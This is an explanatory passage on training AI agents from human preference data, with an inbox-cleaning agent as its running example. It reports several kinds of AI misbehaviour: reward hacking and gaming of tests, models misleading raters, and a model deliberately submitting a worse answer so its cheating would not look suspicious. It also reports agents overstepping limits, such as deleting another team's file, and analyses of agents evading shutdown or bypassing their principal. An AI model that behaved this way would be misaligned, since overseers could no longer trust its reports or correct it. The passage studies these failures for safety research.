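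Each person contributes one click however much is at stake for them, so the reward model would learn the same score whether the minority lost a tenth of a unit each or a thousand. Everyone here answers consistently, but the Bradley–Terry formula treats the split between the two groups as if everyone weakly preferred deletion.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Here it is the user's group, but it could also be the rater's reading of the instruction or the time of year. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the other options.

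The rule can rank an option first even when most people prefer another. Suppose the 60% prefer deletion to archiving and archiving to labelling, while the 40% prefer archiving to labelling and labelling to deletion. Deletion beats each of the other options 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Archiving beats deletion 40% of the time and labelling every time, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model ranks archiving first, although most people prefer deletion. If labelling had not been among the options, deletion would have won. The developer can therefore change the outcome by showing people an extra option, even one that is nobody's favourite.

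Pooling is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Automatic deletion doesn't meet this condition, because people differ far more about it than about archiving. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. A developer who wants that ranking needs other information, such as how much better one option is or what a user would lose.

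Average benefit gives the most influence to the people with the most at stake, and some will exaggerate their stakes. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport what they want, but it limits how much any one person can gain by claiming that an outcome would be catastrophic.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Noise-aware losses change how training treats suspicious labels. One of the simplest, robust DPO, assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being reversed:

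corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the label as recorded − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

When the rate of flipped labels, ε, is 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over random flips, it equals the loss on the correct labels. The formula cannot be used at ε = 0.5, because the labels then contain no information.

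Some pairs are easier to get wrong than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same probability formula as the inbox update but predicts a separate flip rate for each pair, from features such as answer length. With Llama 3.1 8B and 40% of labels flipped, the paper's method picked the better answer in 79% of test pairs, compared with 67% for the next best method. The test favoured the paper's method because the researchers generated the flips with the same type of formula that the method fits.

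*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a reliability weight. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, one-half removes its influence on training, and 0 reverses it. The method, RW-DPO, lowers the weight when the model being trained confidently predicts the opposite preference. The researchers randomly flipped labels in about 20,000 comparisons and trained a small language model on them. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored its answers higher than those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels.

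| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, an earlier method that corrects individual labels | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both methods that treat each comparison separately did better than ordinary DPO when no flips were added. But RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. Luo and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how reliably anyone can tell from a single label whether it was flipped. Someone who knows that the true gap between two options is 2, and who considers a flipped and an unflipped label equally likely, would still be wrong 12% of the time. For a close call, they could do little better than guessing. Having a second person judge the same pair would help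 more than improving the formula.

Close calls also matter a great deal to training. Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps between the two options removed nearly all of the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Reversing all of the close calls is a severe test, because real raters would get about half of them right.

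None of these results shows that noise-aware losses can handle real disagreement. Luo and colleagues used comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose labels were generated by AI, as Liu, Shi and Sun note, and random flips are the easiest kind of error to correct. If the data came from the users of the automatic-deletion feature, the model would learn the majority's view, which would contradict the labels from the other 40%. A method that discounts or reverses contradicted labels could then discount or reverse the preferences of the people who stand to lose 10.

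### Modelling raters, disagreement and individuals

Another approach gives each rater a reliability parameter, b, which multiplies the gap between the two options' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. With a gap of 2, a rater with b = 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, one with b = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time, and one with b = 0 chooses at random. The model can then learn more from reliable raters. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that one number per person is restrictive, because someone may judge code well and poetry badly. They describe versions in which reliability depends on the topic.

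The model still assumes that everyone wants the same thing and differs only in how well they recognise it. A user who consistently prefers deletion when most people prefer archiving will look unreliable. If the fit allows negative values of b, her votes for deletion may even count as evidence for archiving.

Distributional reward models don't make this assumption. They predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single score, so an option that divides people gets a wide range. A cautious policy can then rank options by the low end of their ranges. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a mix of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts written to trick a chatbot. With the cautious ranking, this fell to 13%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

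The predicted ranges are only a rough guide to what people disagree about. Given one disputed pair and one that raters agreed on, the best distributional models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested identified the disputed pair about 62% of the time in one collection and 65% in the other. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. A wide range for automatic deletion would be a sign that users are divided, but the developer could not tell from it whether the minority would lose 10 units or a tenth of a unit, because their clicks would be the same either way.

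Liu, Shi and Sun argue that developers must first decide whose preferences they want to estimate: everyone's on average, those of a subgroup, or those of one person. An agent working on one user's inbox should estimate that user's preferences. Personalisation is meant to do this by giving the reward model information about the user.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this with 87 people, who compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on facts and preferences from their previous chats, and the other did not. When the model had ordinary instructions on using memory, people preferred the personalised answer in 39% of comparisons and the other in 42%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memory wherever possible, preference for the personalised answer fell to 35%.

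The researchers then trained a small reward model that took the user's memories into account. It correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people outside its training data, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. They tested it only on the 291 pairs in which somebody had called one answer much better, so it would probably do worse on mild preferences. It also applied the same weights to everyone, so it learned when people in general want an assistant to use what it remembers. That is useful for a new user but is little help in predicting one person's unusual tastes.

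An inbox agent can learn its user's preferences by starting with what most people want and updating on her own answers and past behaviour. It should give recent evidence more weight, because her circumstances change. A student who deleted everything at the end of each term may now be a lawyer who has to keep her mail for seven years, and an agent that weighted all her past choices equally would be slow to notice the change.

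## How does training against a learned preference signal go wrong?

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor training signal. Developers usually check it on answers the agent gave before this training. Training then shifts the agent towards whatever answers score highest, including ones that were rare in the check. If the reward model overrates some of those, training makes them common.

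Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the learned signal but fails to achieve the goal that signal is meant to represent. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

### A reward model that ranks 92% of pairs correctly

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A model can answer a request in only three ways:

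| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned score is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward. The rare output has far more of this feature than the other two outputs. For an agent managing an inbox, the rare output might be a run that deletes everything and then writes an unusually confident report.

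The reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different outputs drawn at random from this model. All of its mistakes involve the rare output, which it ranks above both of the others. A developer who tested the reward model on a few hundred ordinary pairs would probably be pleased with it.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With Gans's numbers, this gives:

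| Samples | Rare output chosen | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four samples, the set nearly always contains a good output and seldom contains the rare one, so selection helps. With a hundred samples, the rare output appears at least once 87% of the time, and the reward model picks it whenever it does. Quality peaks at four samples, and from nineteen onwards the system does worse than it would without a reward model. The learned score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only that score would think the system was steadily improving.

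Unlike the random label errors in the previous section, this error doesn't average out, because the selection procedure selects for it. Reinforcement learning also selects for it. Gans shows that as the penalty on drifting from the starting model shrinks towards zero, the trained policy ends up producing only the rare output, which has a quality of 0.4.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

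Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Nobody can measure true human preference at every step of training, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

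The gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, but the team found no clean rule for the effect of data.

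Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat the true quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve and ask how much any policy could gain from M comparisons if its average drift is at most K. The answer is

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ measures how much answers vary in quality and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. The policy hits whichever of the two ceilings is lower. The ceiling on data exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. The best it can do is find the best answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with their number. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

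The drift budget should grow with the logarithm of pM. With a smaller budget, the policy leaves some of the information from people's comparisons unused, and with a larger one it starts to exploit the reward model's errors. A developer who doubles the number of comparisons can therefore allow about 0.7 more units of drift, regardless of how many comparisons they started with.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its judgements. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. But plain log M fitted nearly as well, and for the smallest model the two fits were too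 close to distinguish. The results are therefore strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but less certain evidence for the square root.

The advice on budgets is harder to follow than it looks from the formula, because the researchers found each peak using the gold scores, which a real developer doesn't have, and nobody knows p for a real set of requests. They also reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

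The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. In the proof, the reward model's score is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and optimising harder against such a score can't lower true quality on average. Quality falls when the score is consistently wrong in one direction, as it is for Gans's rare output.

### When the person sees only the report

A gold reward model's scores also define true quality, whereas people can be fooled because they have limited time and see only part of what happened.

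In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at convincing these people but not at getting the answers right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and by 18 on the programs.

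Although nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, the question-answering model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people ran even when it was wrong. The models were small and the time limits tight, so careful readers would have caught more of the errors. But someone judging an agent's work may have no more time than these participants did, and may have far more to check.

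The problem is worse with agents because an agent may take hundreds of actions and then describe them in a few sentences. If the rater reads only those sentences, the agent's actions can affect its score only by changing what the report says. Suppose one inbox agent archives 2,000 old messages and another deletes them and empties the trash. Both report that the inbox is tidy, but the second can add that it freed four gigabytes of storage. If raters like that detail, the reward model will learn to favour the second run, and training will then make permanent deletion more common, even if no rater prefers deletion.

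Asking the agent what it did is a weak check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models all took banned shortcuts on security tasks set by the British government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. Anthropic documented another case in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

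The best-known failure of a preference signal in a released product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which made the model sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger, so OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

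The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the evaluation and trial results. Like comparisons between answers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers record how people react at the moment of reading. A person may approve of advice then and regret following it a month later.

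### Models that work for the grader

In all these cases, training could have rewarded a bad habit without the model knowing how it was scored. A more capable model may work out that its answers are being graded and aim directly for a high grade. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grade behaves the same as one that pursues its developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

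The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing what the grader rewards and what the developer or the users want instead.
2. They trained one copy of the model on documents that assign one preference to the grader and the opposite preference to the other party.
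3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed.

A model that ignores its grader should follow the same party, either the developer or the users, in both cases, while a reward-seeker should side with whichever party the grader favours. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognised the test. Documents that described only the grader would not have been enough, because a model might reasonably infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

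They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that developed its abilities without any safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking that promise. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later versions also sided with the grader more often on coding tasks with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Their treatment of conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

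Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. On average, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 afterwards.

The grader in these documents was an automated program that scores code, so the results don't show that human comparisons make models seek reward. But Højmark and colleagues also count reward models as graders, and the same explanation would apply to them, since pleasing the grader is a single strategy that works in many training tasks. They also worry that the tendency is hard to train away. If a developer penalises a reward-seeking model for deleting mail, the model may learn only that this grader penalises deletion, and its behaviour could change again when it expects nobody to look.

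### How often agents cheat now

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes four rates from the same test that appeared in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

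| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An agent cleaning up an inbox could easily make the same mistake.

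We can't tell from these rates whether preference training causes the cheating. The models differ in size, data, training rewards and the effort their developers put into preventing cheating, and developers train agents heavily on automatic checks as well as on preferences. To measure the effect of preference training, researchers would have to train the same starting model with and without it. The table does show that a very capable agent need not cheat often, at least in tests like these. Whether the low rates carry over to real work depends partly on whether the models can detect that they are being tested.

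An agent's tendency to cheat also depends on what it sees of its teammates' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of that work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated to pass the visible tests, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. These agents were trying to satisfy automatic checks rather than human raters, but the result suggests that tests of single agents could underestimate cheating in teams.

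### Testing the remedies

The standard defence is the drift penalty, weighted by β. In Gans's example, a β of 1 hardly changes the policy, and average quality rises only from 0.74 to 0.75. At 0.03 it reaches 0.86, higher than any number of samples achieved. Quality drops to 0.78 at 0.01 and to 0.55 at 0.005, where the policy gives the rare output 69% of the time. A well-chosen penalty works, but the developer can't tell from the learned scores which β is right, and so needs an independent measure of quality. In their experiments with reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

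A drift penalty also measures how unusual a behaviour was before training, regardless of how much harm it does. If a behaviour originally appeared once in every N runs, making it certain produces a drift equal to the natural logarithm of N. Turning Gans's rare output from one answer in fifty into every answer therefore produces a drift of about 3.9 units. Aouad and colleagues would recommend a limit of about 12.6 units for 300,000 fully relevant comparisons. Within that limit, training could make the model always do something it would originally have done once in 300,000 runs, such as emptying the trash after being asked to sort the mail.

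Another approach is to leave the general model unchanged and use a scoring rule to choose among its answers when someone uses it. Gans recommends this when people's objectives vary or change, because the developer can replace the rule without retraining the model. It would suit the student who became a lawyer and now has to keep her mail. But it doesn't protect against a wrong score. Best-of-100 sampling selects answers this way, and it lowered quality to 0.47.

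An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, usually from different random starting points. The system can take the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. Suppose three reward models all score the good output at 0.62, but give the rare output 0.64, 0.55 and 0.50. The lowest score for the rare output is 0.50, so the good output wins however many samples the system draws. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) found that this kind of cautious scoring practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, again with a gold model in place of people.

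An ensemble of reward models works only if the models make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members often share errors, as one would expect of models trained on the same labels. If raters liked the confident report that followed a deletion, all three models will score it highly, and their agreement will make the score seem more reliable than it is.

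Ensembles also take a lot of computation, since the developer has to train and run several large models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single reward model meant to give similar protection. The model describes each answer by a set of factors that can't be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The score is a weighted sum of the factors that remain. The idea is that a few useful factors should explain most human choices, leaving little room for shortcuts such as rewarding length or a particular style.

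Like distributional reward models, this model gives ranges instead of single numbers, but here a wide range can also mean that the model was trained on too little data. Duan and colleagues report less overoptimisation than with the other methods they tested, and better results on unfamiliar kinds of data. The method should help most with answers unlike anything in the training data, where the ranges should be wide. It is less likely to help with a feature that raters consistently rewarded, because consistent ratings tend to produce narrow ranges.

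Developers can correct the error itself by collecting new labels. People compare the answers the policy gives now, as they did throughout training in the robot and Atari experiments. In Gans's example, only about 39 of 1,000 random pairs from the starting model compare the rare output with a different one. If each pair instead contains one answer from the starting model and one chosen by best-of-100 sampling, about 853 do. With these extra comparisons, the reward model can quickly learn to score the rare output lower. Optimisation may then find another overrated answer, in which case the developer has to repeat the process.

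New labels don't help when raters can't see what is wrong. If the rare output is a run in which the agent deletes everything and writes a good report, another 853 comparisons of reports will make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. Raters need a record of the agent's actions, which here would show that it deleted 2,000 messages and emptied the trash. For longer tasks, few people will read the whole record.

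Developers can use another model to review an agent's reasoning and actions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a language model that does this in the institute's cheating tests, flagging anything outside the permitted scope. The institute warns that this monitor may miss cases and treats its counts as lower bounds. A developer could also use the monitor's verdicts as a training reward, but they would then be another learned score with errors that the policy could learn to exploit. Keeping at least one monitor out of training gives the developer a measure that the policy has not been trained to satisfy.

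## Would an agent that is unsure what people want keep to its authority?

A policy trained to treat a reward model's score as its goal learns to exploit the model's errors. An agent could instead treat everything it has learned as evidence about a goal it doesn't fully know. It would then have a reason to let people stop it, since a person who says no probably knows something it doesn't. This is the strongest theoretical case for relying on learned preferences. If it holds, an agent might stay within its authority even when no one has written down the limits.

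### A game in which only the person knows the goal

The argument starts from assistance games, models in which the agent must infer the goal from what a person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the best-known version, usually called CIRL. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a hidden quantity, θ. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. There is no separate reward for teaching or learning, but both receive more reward if the person teaches and the robot learns.

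In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if the robot saw her do this, it would conclude that she wants paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that assumes people always act as if they were alone does not account for their choosing actions to teach it.

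### Why a veto is worth having

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that is unsure what a person wants would let her switch it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to her. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

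Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. If the person knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot defers because her decision gives it information about U, so it needs no separate rule about obedience. A switch tripped at random by lightning would not give it that information.

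Suppose the inbox agent is considering deleting old mail. It correctly believes that this is worth +1 to its principal with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. A perfect reviewer would prevent every loss, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.7.

Real reviewers miss some bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in one condition approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts. The table applies that rate to the inbox example and also includes a much more careless reviewer, who stops only 13.6% of bad actions. It assumes that every reviewer approves every good action.

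| Reviewer | Bad actions stopped | Value of deferring | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Like the study's participants | 59.7% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Careless | 13.6% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0.10 | 0 |

The last column is also the largest burden that asking can place on the principal before the agent does better by acting alone. If the burden of an interruption is 0.1, the agent should still consult someone like the study's participants, but not the careless reviewer. Even if asking places no burden on her, the agent should stop consulting the careless reviewer if she rejects more than about 12% of good actions.

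An agent that is wrongly certain the deletion is good sees no reason to defer. It values both acting alone and deferring to a perfect reviewer at 1, although the deletion is still worth only 0.1 on average, so any drawback to asking, however small, tips it towards acting. Partial overconfidence has a similar effect. The inbox agent in the earlier example became 91% sure of a goal its principal didn't have. An agent that is 91% sure a deletion is good expects to gain only 0.02 by deferring to the careless reviewer.

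Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied people who err more often when less is at stake, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. In the inbox example, a person who follows this curve approves the good deletion 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, which makes deferring worth 0.44. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 0.05, and the agent would do better to ignore her. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

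When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × q

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and q is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and less when she vetoes at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

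Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants asks about the wrong actions or does too little, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Obeying an order or treating it as evidence

An agent that defers to people because their orders are evidence of what they want will stop deferring once it thinks it knows better. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that when people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot that infers their preferences from those orders and acts on its estimate can do better than one that always obeys. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. As the robot learns, it ends up following an order only when the order is the best action.

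That proof assumes the robot has the right model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong model. Robots that tracked irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have, but in the end still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots that lacked a relevant feature obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had just followed orders. Suppose the inbox agent's model leaves out legal record-keeping. When the lawyer it works for, who must keep her mail for seven years, says "delete nothing", the agent may interpret the order as a mistake by someone who usually likes a tidy inbox.

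The paper suggests a trial period. The robot obeys its first few orders and checks how often it would have chosen the same actions based on its own estimates. If its choices would often have been different, it probably lacks a relevant feature and should go on obeying. In simulation, a trial of ten orders recovered much of the performance that robots with missing features had lost, and only slightly reduced the performance of the others. The researchers want robots eventually to decide when to obey, but to "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime.

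*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this trial would miss. If the robot's software records two different actions as the same one, the robot's predictions look perfect throughout the trial, but afterwards it can choose the worse action every time. An inbox agent would have this fault if it logged both archiving and deleting as "removed from inbox".

Carey's main example is a programming mistake. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the agent value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty agent expects to gain either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever it learns about the person, and it has no reason to obey an order to shut down. The resulting disasters occur in 5% of games and lower the average result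 by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the best outcome is worth.

Carey then had the agent shut down automatically on command, whatever it had calculated. With this override, the person could order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeyed, which gave an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent could reach its goal by a route on which the shutdown command was unavailable, it took that route and the average fell below zero again. Rewarding the agent for shutting down did not fix this. With a large reward, even the working agent shut itself down and produced nothing. With a reward equal to what it would otherwise have earned, it still avoided the button whenever doing so brought any benefit.

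In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) show that a robot can stop deferring even without a programming error, though they partly accept the reply from CIRL's defenders that any method fails if someone programs it wrongly. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can take action A, worth −1, or action B, worth +1. It proposes A, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that A is bad, but stays on so that it can propose B in the next round. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this, because the robot can then infer from a shutdown order that it has nothing better to offer. Preference comparisons have a similar gap when people can't answer "neither".

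Freedman and Gleave also point out that people judge long plans less accurately than single steps. Breaking a plan into steps makes it easier to check but requires more questions, and few people would want a household robot that asked before picking up every mug. If questions burden people, even a well-designed robot will sometimes act without asking, and the post leaves open whether that counts as accepting correction.

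A robot with a correct list of possible goals can still be impossible to correct if it misreads the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot each have one building block left to place. Her shape needs both blocks at the side, while the other possible shape needs one at the side and one on top. If she places hers at the side, a robot that assumes she is working alone only doubles the odds of her shape, because the move fits either one. If it started more than two-thirds sure of the other shape, it still thinks that shape is likelier and puts its block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If she places hers on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, with the same result.

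The robot can resolve the ambiguity by reading her move as a message. Someone who wanted the other shape could have avoided confusion by placing her block on top, so a block at the side means that she wants both blocks at the side. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reading identifies the goal in one step in games where every goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty. The result is useful for a robot with two candidate shapes, but it doesn't help a principal whose goal isn't among the robot's candidates.

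All of these models assume that people choose according to some utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that behaviour alone can't show both what people want and how rational they are, so a designer has to assume something about one to learn the other. When the principal vetoes a deletion, the agent's prior assumptions partly determine whether it interprets the veto as a preference or a mistake.

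### When each side knows something different

The off-switch result also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot can do best by bypassing even a perfectly rational person. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

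| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and waits only with new code. Running old code unasked is worth 1 on average, because it gains 3 when the code suits the system and loses only 1 when it doesn't. The user can also treat every request as a warning that the code is new.

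If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an agent can communicate everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. Partial communication is less reliable, and in some games it makes the best agent defer less. Giving the person more information or the agent less can also reduce how often the agent defers.

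An inbox agent that has read 2,000 messages is in a similar position. Its principal knows about her tax return but not what is in each message, and she won't read them all before approving a plan. Her veto is far more useful if the agent asks to "delete 2,000 old messages, including 14 receipts from this tax year" than if it gives only the number of messages.

### A stated goal as evidence

Agents can also apply this uncertainty to written instructions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice tells a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but forgets that it might meet lava. A robot that follows her reward function literally drives through the lava, because the function doesn't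 penalise it.

The cautious robot considers many possible true rewards. It assumes that Alice was likely to write a given reward function to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the places she was thinking of:

P(written reward, given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour there)

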